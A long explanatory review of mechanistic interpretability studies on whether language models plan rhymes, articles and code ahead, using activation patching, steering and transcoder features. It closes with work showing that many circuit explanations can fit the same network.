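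If the ending changes when a researcher removes the model's internal state for "rabbit", the model was probably relying on that state. A change after adding a state for "green" shows that the model can use such a state, but it may not normally form one.

### How researchers change an activation

In activation patching, the method Hanna and Ameisen used on the animal stories, a researcher replaces an activation in a run on one prompt with the matching activation from a run on another. The replacement can affect everything the model computes afterwards, in higher layers and at later tokens. Patching a whole activation changes all its contents at once, including topic and grammar. A researcher can be more precise by patching only one component, such as an attention head, one of the many units that carry information between tokens.

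Steering adds a vector v to the activation:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. The vector must represent the content the researcher wants to add, and one way to obtain it is to compare the model's activations on two sets of prompts.

To change a single feature, a researcher first needs an auxiliary network that breaks the model's computation into features. A transcoder learns to imitate the part of a layer that works on each token separately. It turns the input h of that part into a long list of feature values z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the output from the list:

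z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the numbers in W and b, and f is a fixed function. Each feature i has its own column dᵢ in W_dec, which is the direction that the feature adds to the output. Multiplying the feature's value by c therefore changes the output by

(c − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

Setting c to 0 removes the feature's contribution, which researchers call ablation. Setting it to 5 boosts the feature, and a negative value pushes the model in the opposite direction. Researchers usually choose a feature's name by reading the texts that activate it most.

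### Rabbits, habits and the colour green

Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from "rabbit", the last word of the carrot couplet. Using a transcoder with 30 million features, they traced which features had helped to produce the word and which earlier features had activated those. An important group was at the line break, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped to activate others, at the end of the second line, that make the model more likely to say the word.

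This trace describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. The switch to "habit" described earlier came from suppressing "rabbit" at the line break. The new word still rhymes, so the intervention hadn't just damaged the model's ability to finish a couplet. They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature taken from another poem. This made the model likely to end the line with "green", even though that word doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

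The "green" intervention was then repeated at each token in turn, and it changed the last word only at the line break. If the feature just pushed the model to say "green" next, the intervention should have worked at least as well right before the last word. The model must instead have used attention to retrieve the information from the line break when it needed a final word.

Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "like" and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Without "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote about "a powerful habit". If the plan had affected only the final word, the model would have written "like a starving habit". When the researchers sampled 500 whole lines for each intervention, the structure of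 the lines also changed to lead up to the new word.

To see whether this worked more widely, they added the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. These are some of the lines they list as successes:

| First line ends with | With "rabbit" added | With "green" added |
|---|---|---|
| "its gentle light" | "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." | "Upon the meadow's verdant green." |
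| "the raindrops fall" | "Soft and slow like a timid hare." | "And all the world is wet and green." |
| "a reader's delight" | "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." | "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." |
| "a bot named Claude" | "Who loved to chat like a rabbit." | "who tried to be helpful and green." |

The 70% figure covers only the last word of each line, so it measures forward planning. The lines vary in how well they prepare for that word. Pages that "hop and bounce" lead up to a rabbit, and a meadow leads up to "green", but "helpful and" would suit "kind" or "wise" much better than "green". The line about a hare doesn't contain the word "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word, and that the researchers counted successes somewhat loosely.

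Maar and colleagues' regeneration test could measure backward planning in these lines. A researcher would remove the first line and the last word, then check how often the model supplies "rabbit" or "green" again.

### From the noun to its article

Hanna and Ameisen changed features in Qwen-3 models to find out how they choose between "a" and "an". Judging by outputs alone, a model might link "financial records" directly to "an" and pick the noun afterwards. If so, removing its representation of "accountant" before the article shouldn't change its choice of article.

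A program selected the features for each prompt. A planning feature had to be active at the last token, "is", and meet at least one of two other conditions: it raised the score of the expected noun or the beginning of that noun, or the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. For the accountant prompt, the selection included features for the word "accountant" and for saying "acc". Selecting features by hand gave similar results.

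Hanna and Ameisen set a model's planning features to zero when it had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five when it had chosen the wrong one. On prompts that required "an", zeroing the features made "an" less likely and boosting them made it much more likely, with slightly larger gains in bigger models. Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often get "an" wrong. Neither intervention had much effect on prompts that required "a".

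These results need a control because the researchers separated the prompts by whether the model answered correctly, and a disturbance will tend to make correct answers worse and wrong answers better. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated both interventions on randomly chosen features active at the same token. Zeroing random features occasionally did harm, but boosting them didn't help, so the gains from boosting are the stronger evidence that the original features matter.

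The difference between the articles probably arises because "a" is the default, which a model can write even without representing "vet". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning features matter more when a model has to depart from this default. But boosting a noun that needs "a" also did little to correct models that had written "an". The features may therefore help a model write "an" but not "a". If so, the models have learned only part of the rule that links nouns to articles.

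Hanna and Ameisen obtained a similar result by tracing how much of the total influence on the output passed through the planning features. This share was larger when a model correctly wrote "an" than when it got "an" wrong. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The share was never large, but they didn't expect it to be, because much of the computation goes into working out that the sentence needs an article at all.

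### Could "accountant" push directly towards "an"?

A noun's representation could affect the article in a very simple way. After its last layer, a model scores every token by comparing the final activation with a fixed vector for that token. Let u_an be the vector for "an". Leaving aside a rescaling step, changing feature i changes the score of "an" directly by

(c − 1) zᵢ (dᵢ · u_an)

If dᵢ and u_an point in similar directions, their dot product dᵢ · u_an is positive, and the "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" without any other component. If another mechanism raised the scores of both "a" and "an" whenever an article was due, the two effects together could explain the results.

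Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the model's other features at their usual values, so that only the planning features' direct effect could reach the output. Zeroing the planning features then harmed performance less than before, and boosting them harmed it as often as it helped. In a separate experiment, steering with the planning features often made the models write the planned noun but seldom made them write an article. The noun's representation therefore seems to affect the output largely through later features, including some that make the model more likely to write "a" or "an".

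This makes a direct link from noun to article an unlikely explanation. The route through later features might still be a learned association between "accountant" and "an", but that would meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning, since the noun's representation would cause the model to write "an".

The zeroing results also count against a link from the description to "an" that doesn't involve the noun. They don't quite rule it out, because the selected features may represent something broader than the noun. A feature for accounting in general would probably meet the selection conditions, since many texts about accounting contain the word "accountant". It would also respond to "financial records" in the prompt, and could make "an" more likely before the model had represented a specific noun.

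A better test would replace the features for "accountant" with features for "bookkeeper". Both nouns fit the description, but they need different articles, so if the model switched to "a", the topic couldn't explain the change. The exact content of a feature can be important. With Spanish prompts, Hanna and Ameisen found features that responded to the English word for the answer, such as "octopus". English nouns have no grammatical gender, which may be one reason why the models often chose the wrong Spanish article.

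The medium-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had far fewer planning features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. So the medium-sized models may often wrongly write "a" because they haven't represented the noun strongly enough in time, while the larger model's mistakes probably have another cause.

### Steering towards another rhyme

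Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's parameters. Maar and colleagues looked for a cheaper method that would work on many open models and wouldn't need a transcoder. They took 85 first lines from each of two rhyme families and compared the model's average activations at the end of the lines:

s = 1.5 × (average for the target rhyme − average for the original rhyme)

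Averaging should cancel out most of the features particular to each line and leave those the lines in a family share. The researchers chose the factor of 1.5 because slightly stronger steering gave more consistent results. They added the vector s in only one layer and at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position that worked best. They added nothing to the activations in the second line, so the steering could affect that line only through attention.

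In one example, the first line was "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Without steering, Gemma 2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two continuations differ right after "above", well before the rhyme, and "bathed in a golden" leads up to "light" in a way that "where true joy will" doesn't.

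Maar and colleagues tested 20 pairs of rhyme families, with 1,000 steered couplets for each pair. Most of the 23 models produced the rhyme they were steered toward about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming without steering.

The researchers applied their regeneration test to the steered lines. The regenerated words belonged to the target rhyme family about as often as they had belonged to the original family in unsteered couplets. So steering had also changed the earlier words, which now led towards the new rhyme.

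Steering gives better evidence of backward planning than regeneration without steering, where a topic shared by both lines could explain the result. With steering, the first line keeps its original topic while the target rhyme changes. But the steering vector may also contain information about a topic. If most of the lines ending in "boat" are about water, adding their average could introduce that topic along with the rhyme. Maar and colleagues could check this by calculating the vector from lines with the same rhymes but unrelated topics.

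Steering worked at the last word of the first line in every model, usually in the lower layers, where activations may still mainly represent the word the model has just read. The intervention could therefore resemble replacing "wing" with "light" in the prompt, which would change the rhyme even if the model improvises. This makes the new rhyme alone weak evidence of planning. The changes to the middle words are much more informative because they show that something about the rhyme affects those words, though it could be the sound rather than a particular word such as "light".

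### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues used the same method on questions with one-word answers. They chose 20 pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that suggested one noun or the other. They then steered the model at the end of a new question. When they steered it from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a", the answer more often changed to the new noun, and "a" became more common before it. They found that articles shifted this way in all 23 models.

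They interpret it as backward planning, because the model writes the article before the noun. However, every pair combined a noun that takes "a" with one that takes "an", so the steering vector could include the model's preparation for the article as well as for the noun. It might push the model to write "a", which would then make "heart" more likely than "eye". Hanna and Ameisen's direct-effects test deals with part of this problem for their features, but steering with an average difference doesn't separate the two influences.

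Using pairs that share an article, such as "eye" and "ear", would test whether the vector can change the noun alone. If it did, that would show that steering can carry information about the noun separately from the article. This test couldn't show backward planning by itself, since both answers begin with "an".

### Two attention heads that carry the rhyme

Maar and colleagues studied how a state at the end of the first line affects words in the second, using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They steered the model at the line break in layer 27 and examined points near the middle of the second line where steering greatly changed the next-token probabilities. Two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, seemed to carry much of the effect.

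The researchers tested these heads with activation patching. They ran the model without steering, but gave the two heads the activations they would have had with steering. At each chosen point, they took the model's score for the first token of the steered continuation and subtracted its score for the first token of the usual one. A positive difference means the model is more likely to start the steered continuation than the usual one.

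| Second line so far | Steered continuation | Usual continuation | Difference without steering | With two heads patched | With full steering | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And stood for years, enduring" | "sun and rain" | "every trick" | −2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| "Now he's laid upon the floor," | "quite sick" | "in vain" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "Soaring above" | "bathed in golden light" | "where true joy will sing" | −14.50 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
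| "Echoing whispers of legends, though the" | "the ages they sing" | "day and the night" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

The last column shows how much of the change from steering the two heads reproduce. For the first couplet, this is

(4.61 + 2.60) ÷ (5.48 + 2.60) ≈ 0.89

The scores are logarithmic, so a difference of −2.60 means the model gives "every" about 13 times the probability of "sun". With only the two heads patched, "sun" is about 100 times as likely as "every". In the last couplet, patching shifts the scores most of the way but doesn't change which word is more likely.

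The first couplet illustrates backward planning. The patch steered the model towards the rhyme in "rain", but it also affected the choice of "sun" two words earlier. "Sun and" makes "rain" a natural ending. If the model were improvising, there would be no reason to expect it to favour "sun" over "every" at that point.

Throughout the second line, the two heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They have an important effect on the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line. Later components in layers 30 to 39 turn the information the heads copy into predictions of particular words. Maar and colleagues found that these heads did little in the question-answering task, where another head in layer 39 seemed more important. So Gemma 2 9B doesn't appear to have a single planning mechanism for both tasks.

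The figures come from only four couplets, and the researchers chose points where steering had a large effect. They are good evidence that these heads can carry information about a rhyme to the middle of a line, but they don't show how often the heads do so, or whether the heads carry a planned word or only its sound.

### Exchanging one planned word for another

A more recent Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), changed the planned word without changing the rhyme. It mainly examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change to an activation would affect the model's output at that token and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gave them a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation in the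 "light" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "light" immediately or later.

They used these directions to exchange one word for another. An activation that contains an amount a of "fight" and an amount b of "light" is

h = a v_fight + b v_light + r

where r is everything that lies outside those two directions. The exchange swaps the two amounts and leaves r unchanged:

h′ = b v_fight + a v_light + r

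Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the strongest word in their readout was "Soccer", and the model said "Soccer". When they replaced soccer with rugby in the model's internal state, it said "Rugby". Similar replacements across more categories brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The model's report therefore depended on an internal state that the researchers could identify. But they made the replacement at every token, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model had picked soccer before it had to answer. The guessing games in earlier studies left the same question open.

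In the couplet experiment, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night," and the readout contained "fight" at the start of the second line. The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

"Light" and "fight" both rhyme with "night", so a change in the stored rhyme sound can't explain the result. The model's choice between "coming" and "morning" depended on which of the two words it represented, and "morning" suits "light" better than it suits "fight". This fits backward planning towards a particular word. Maar and colleagues' steering couldn't establish this because it changed the whole rhyme family.

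One couplet can't show how often the model works this way. The experiment does show that a representation of a later word influences an earlier word. But Gurnee and colleagues swapped the words at every token, including the one just before "coming", so the influence may not have come from the line break. Swapping the words only at the line break, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "green", would show whether a plan formed there is enough to change both words.

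The "light" direction might also contain some of "morning", since the two words often appear together. If so, the exchange could push the model towards "morning" without any planning. Gurnee and colleagues checked for a similar problem in factual questions that require an unstated step. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered "8", but exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed its answer to "6". Across 50 such questions, these exchanges produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

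The "spider" direction might also have partly encoded "8", so the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. The equivalent check for the couplet would be to swap "coming" for "morning" directly. If the "light" direction works only because it partly encodes "morning", this swap and the one using "light" should take effect at about the same depth.

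## Do models that write rhymes all work the same way?

Models other than Claude can also finish a couplet. Given a first line that ends in "dawn's deceitful light", Qwen-3 14B wrote "A heart once whole now fractured, lost in endless, silent night." Researchers have looked inside several open models that can do this, and the models don't all seem to reach the rhyme the same way. Some retrieve it from the first line when the second is nearly finished. At least one copies information about the rhyme to the line break and relies on that copy. Researchers disagree about whether these models also choose the earlier words in the second line to suit the rhyme.

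### Retrieving the rhyme late in the line

Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models of different sizes to complete couplets from 985 first lines, which Qwen-3 32B had written for the study on 43 topics. Because the lines were new, the models were less likely to recall a poem from training. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs such as "craze" and "page" that share only a vowel sound. The smallest models mostly failed to rhyme. Given "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model ended its line with "tender fruit", while the 1.7B model ended with "bound in love".

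The researchers then used transcoders to trace what had led to the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models they found a recurring sequence. One of their examples is "Fury burns where calm once stayed", which the 14B model followed with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid":

1. At the end of the first line, some features mark the end of a line of poetry and others represent the sound of "-ayed".
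2. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning.
3. About halfway through, features that usually respond a few tokens before the end of a line become active.
4. These features cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound from there.
5. The copied sound makes rhyming words more likely until the model writes "laid". End-of-line features then bring the line to a close.

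To check step 3, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the near-end features soon after the second line began. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two tokens early, and sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". In those models, suppressing the same features reduced rhyming to below 20% on couplets they had always rhymed before. The lines remained fluent, so the intervention hadn't simply broken the models.

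This is good evidence that the near-end features control when a model retrieves the rhyme. It is weaker evidence about what the model retrieves, since a model that had already chosen "laid" could use the same signal to retrieve it. The features in the trace mostly represent sounds, which fits improvisation better, but the sound appears several words before the rhyme is due, so it could still influence the words in between.

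### Do the altered words prepare for the new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added another rhyme's features at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate success given that the best of these models normally rhymes only 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but an improvising model that retrieves a rhyme sound would also switch to the new rhyme.

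Researchers tested for backward planning by removing the last word from two versions of the second line: the original and the one the model wrote while being steered towards a new rhyme. They then had the model supply the missing word in each, again steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the earlier words of the steered line to prepare for that rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more often after those words than after the original ones. It succeeded about equally often after both.

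They also repeated the test without steering. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original words, but only about 60% of the time after the steered words. The researchers had kept only couplets that rhymed, and the models always took their most likely token, so a model given its own words again will write the same last word whether or not those words prepared for it. The difference therefore doesn't show that the original words had prepared for the original rhyme. A fairer comparison would use another unsteered line that the model had written after the same first line.

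In the 8B and 14B models, steering the rhyme features did change words well before the end of the line. The steered lines departed from the originals sooner than lines that the researchers sampled at random, whereas steering the two smallest models had no more effect than random sampling. But Hanna and Ameisen count such changes as backward planning only if the new words suit the new rhyme, and they didn't reliably do so. Boosting features sevenfold might also disturb a model's choice of words without making it plan for the new rhyme.

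In a small minority of couplets, the larger models seemed to plan a few words ahead. For example, a feature for "night" was already active before the model finished the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in simple children's stories, a sentence that began "She saw a cat" could continue with "in the night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the chosen word, made sense and had earlier words that led up to it.

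### Improvised verse and planned code

The small model Gemma-2-2B also seems to retrieve its rhymes late. Nainani and colleagues reached this conclusion with a partly automated procedure for classifying outputs as planned or improvised. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but break a component's output into features instead of imitating the component. Testing every feature at every layer and token would take more than 40 million tests per prompt, so they narrowed the search:

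1. For each token the model is about to write, find a set of active features that can recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction when the researchers remove all the others. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 cases, each a feature at one position.
2. Keep the features that promote some token the model writes later, and group those at the same layer and position that promote the same token.
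3. Suppress each group at several strengths. A group passes if this removes the later token and changes the words leading up to it.
4. For the groups that pass, work backwards to the earliest position where suppression still removes the later token.
5. Test the remaining features just before the later token is due. If they affect it there but not earlier, label them as improvisation.

When Nainani and colleagues applied this test to "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", Gemma's reply to the line about a carrot, no group passed. They then examined the features behind "habit" by hand. Some responded to speech sounds, and others to words for compulsion, such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word. The model seems to have combined a sound from the first line with the idea of something a person can't help doing, which would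 let it arrive at "habit" without planning it.

This evidence comes from one poem, and the procedure could have missed a plan. The autoencoders covered only the components that work on each token separately, and they were trained on the base version of the model, not the instruction-tuned version that wrote the line. Still, the late use of sound resembles what Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3.

The same model seemed to plan some of the time when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned model could solve. Their procedure classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from 0. Features that promote "1" were already active when the model was about to write a comma after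 the name of the list. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1".

Nainani and colleagues explain this by saying that the model wrote the comma because it planned to write "1". But closing the bracket ends the instruction, so any change that replaced the comma with a bracket would also have removed the "1". Requiring the features to promote "1" reduces this problem, but among so many features, a few may promote a common token by chance. The researchers acknowledge that some features met their criteria even though most of the tokens those features promoted seemed unrelated to the task. Suppressing equally active features that promote other tokens would show how often such a result occurs without a plan.

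The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 of the problems that the instruction-tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 it had planned. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, the chance of all six being planned ones would be about 1 in 78, so the difference is probably not luck, though the planned problems may just be harder. In one failure, the base version had features for both a correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign in a formula, and it wrote the correct formula when the researchers suppressed the minus sign. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

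### Where the model keeps information about the rhyme

Ma and Rui compared larger models by patching activations between paired prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and began the second line with the same words, such as "and hoped that". After each patch, they checked which word the finished couplet rhymed with. They used five pairs and drew 20 samples per pair at each layer.

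In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme when done in the early layers, but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and worked best at layer 33, where 63% of the couplets took the other rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, and their rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

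Patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer of Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Both models changed their rhyme when Ma and Rui patched the rhyme word itself, with peaks of 74% and 86%. The contrast is too large to be explained by the small number of prompts, though more prompts might show that it depends on the type of rhyme. Steering vectors produced the same contrast between the three models.

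The researchers also patched every layer at once, in 14 models. The table includes the largest model from each family and one smaller one.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |

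A low rate at the line break would mean little if the model could hardly rhyme. Ma and Rui don't report how often each model rhymed without an intervention, so readers can't confirm that the models were equally good at the task. But patching the rhyme word in every layer is nearly the same as changing that word in the prompt, so the middle column should give a rough idea of how well each model rhymes. The three largest models scored between 75% and 85% in that column, so poor rhyming is unlikely to explain the near-zero effect at the line break in two of them.

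In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the information at the line break to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any one of them alone had no measurable effect. They then patched all five together, passing on only the changes that came from the rhyme word. This redirected 57% of couplets, 90% of the effect of patching the whole activation at layer 33. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

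These heads carry information from the last word of the first line, so they may only be copying its sound. An improvising model would also need that sound. The experiment also measured only the final rhyme, and it gave the model the first few words of the second line. It is therefore good evidence of where Gemma-3-27B keeps information about the rhyme, but little evidence of whether the model has chosen a word or prepares for one.

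### Could the plan be at the rhyme word?

A model could also plan without using the line break. Because the prompt specifies a rhyming couplet, a model might begin to represent "night" while it processes "fright". Attention could later retrieve "night" from that position. Patching the line break would then have no effect, as in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the model had a plan.

Patching the activation at "fright" can't show whether a model has planned to rhyme it with "night", because the patch replaces everything in the activation, including both the sound of "fright" and any plan for "night". Losing either could change the rhyme. A better test would change the planned word and leave the sound alone.

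Maar and colleagues tried something like this at the line break in two Gemma models. They calculated a steering vector from first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light" as the last word of the couplet, and applied it to the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", which rhymes with both. Steering changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The effect was weaker than when they steered between rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger.

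This result is better evidence of a planned word than most of the patching experiments, because a change in the rhyme sound can't explain it. However, a change of topic could, since first lines that strongly suggest "night" are probably about darkness or sleep, and the vector may have carried that theme. Only a handful of lines went into the vector, so their themes were unlikely to average out. A stronger experiment would balance the topics and also apply the vector at the rhyme word, including in Qwen and Llama models.

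A model that uses the line break to rhyme may not need it. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break in Gemma 3 27B, the model still rhymed well, though the words before the rhyme led up to it best when nothing was blocked. Blocking attention to both the line break and the rhyme word did much more damage, so the model seems to have two sources for the rhyme. Blocking one source tests whether the model can rhyme without it, whereas patching shows which source the model follows when the two conflict.

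### Why two groups disagree about backward planning

Maar and colleagues found signs of backward planning in all 23 of the open models they tested and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Hanna and Ameisen found little such planning in couplets. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both groups tested Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. But Hanna and Ameisen may have found so little because Qwen-3 rhymes poorly for its size. In Maar and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 rhymed slightly less often than a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters.

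The two groups also looked for backward planning in different ways:

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| What they changed | The whole activation, by the average difference between two rhyme families | Selected features for vowel and consonant sounds |
| How often steering worked | In most models, about as often as they normally rhyme | About 40% of the time in the larger models |
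| First line during the test | Deleted | Kept |
| Evidence of preparation | The second line alone leads back to its rhyme more often than chance | The new rhyme is more likely after the steered words than after the original ones |

Whether the model can see the first line probably matters most. If it can, it can retrieve a rhyme from that line no matter how the second line begins, so any preparation in the second line adds little. Without the first line, even slight preparation can be detectable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that seeing only the middle words raises the model's chance of producing a suitable ending from 1% to 5%. That would be well above Maar and colleagues' baseline, but it might make no visible difference in Hanna and Ameisen's test. Both groups could therefore be right about their own measurements.

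Hanna and Ameisen's steering may also have missed part of the plan. Their rule for finding rhyme features excluded any that responded mainly to one word, because they wanted features for sounds. If a model had a feature for the planned word "night", steering would have left it in place, and the model could have kept choosing middle words that led to "night". More than half of the steered lines didn't end in the new rhyme, which would make any sign of preparation in the rest harder to detect. Looking only at the lines that did wouldn't solve this, since lines that happen to suit the new rhyme are more likely to end in it.

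Maar and colleagues' result has the opposite weakness. Their test can detect small effects, but some of those effects may come from a topic that the two lines share or that the steering vector carries. Doing better than chance is also weak evidence that a model plans its line. From their results, the rhyme probably has some influence on the middle words in many models, but they don't establish that every model with a billion parameters or more builds its lines around a rhyme.

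### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A researcher could apply both steering methods to the same model, such as Qwen-3 14B, and measure both sets of lines in the same way. For each first line, the model would write two second lines, one steered towards rhyme family A and the other towards family B. The researcher would calculate the steering vectors from first lines on matched topics, so that the topic doesn't differ between A and B.

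Let c_A and c_B be the two second lines without their last words. The researcher would delete the first line and turn off the steering, then add up the probabilities the model gives to all the words in each family. The measure of preparation is

D = ln[ P(A | c_A) / P(B | c_A) ] − ln[ P(A | c_B) / P(B | c_B) ]

Suppose words from family A have a total probability of 6% after c_A and 3% after c_B, while words from family B have 2% and 3%. Then D = ln 3 − ln 1 ≈ 1.1. If the middle words don't depend on the rhyme, D should average zero, even if one family contains more common words than the other. The researcher would include every line, whether or not it rhymed, to avoid favouring lines that fitted the rhyme by luck.

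If D is close to zero with both steering methods, Hanna and Ameisen are probably right about Qwen-3, and shared topics may explain Maar and colleagues' result for that model. If D is positive only when the researcher changes the whole activation, the selected sound features probably missed something that guides the middle words. If D is positive with both methods, the researcher could restore the first line and repeat Hanna and Ameisen's comparison. If that comparison showed no difference, it would suggest that the model does prepare for its rhymes, but too weakly for their test to detect.

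If D is positive, the model could be preparing for either a sound or a particular word. The researcher could test which by replacing the two families with two words that rhyme, such as "night" and "light". If the middle words still favoured the word that the model had been steered towards, the rhyme sound couldn't be the reason.

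## Does internal evidence settle the question on its own?

Maar and colleagues changed the internal states of Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, as did Hanna and Ameisen, but the two teams still disagreed about whether those models plan backwards from a rhyme. Better tools might not end such disputes. Studies of much smaller networks have found that several explanations can pass the same tests, even when researchers can examine the whole network.

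### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Its task was XOR, where the output should be 1 only if exactly one input is 1. The network was small enough for the researchers to check every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them got every answer right.

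They then tried to explain each circuit as a set of logic gates. This means choosing which of a neuron's activations count as 0 and which as 1, and the choice can change what the neuron seems to compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1 and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if everything above 0.3 counts as 1, but AND if only values above 0.7 do. An interpretation must also agree with the neurons in the next layer, but each circuit still had about 536 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

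Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searching for groups of neurons that could act as those gates. To test a match, they replaced a group's activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 mappings that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions didn't single out one explanation either.

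As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Not all of these alternatives would matter for planning. If two circuits do the same thing with different neurons, the choice between them wouldn't change whether the model plans. Running a circuit alone also shows only that it can compute XOR, not that the intact network relies on it. Token order limits the possible explanations of a language model too, since an activation at the line break can't depend on later words. But a researcher might interpret that activation either as "rabbit" or as a general idea of small animals plus the sound of "grab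 it", much as the neuron above could be interpreted as OR or AND.

Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained even when they chose the simplest circuit. They suggest stricter criteria, which would require researchers to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Or they could accept more than one explanation, provided that each helps people predict or control the network.

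### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A flexible enough search can even match an algorithm to a network that can't do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied searches that use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that transforms a network's activation h. Researchers replace the part of φ(h) that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables, then transform the result back:

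h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one part replaced)

They count how often the network's output then matches the algorithm's output after the same change. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect match always exists between an algorithm and a network that solves the same task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
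- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the map φ can recover the input from the activation, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the change, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, much as the conversions in Anderson's proof reconstruct the original theory.

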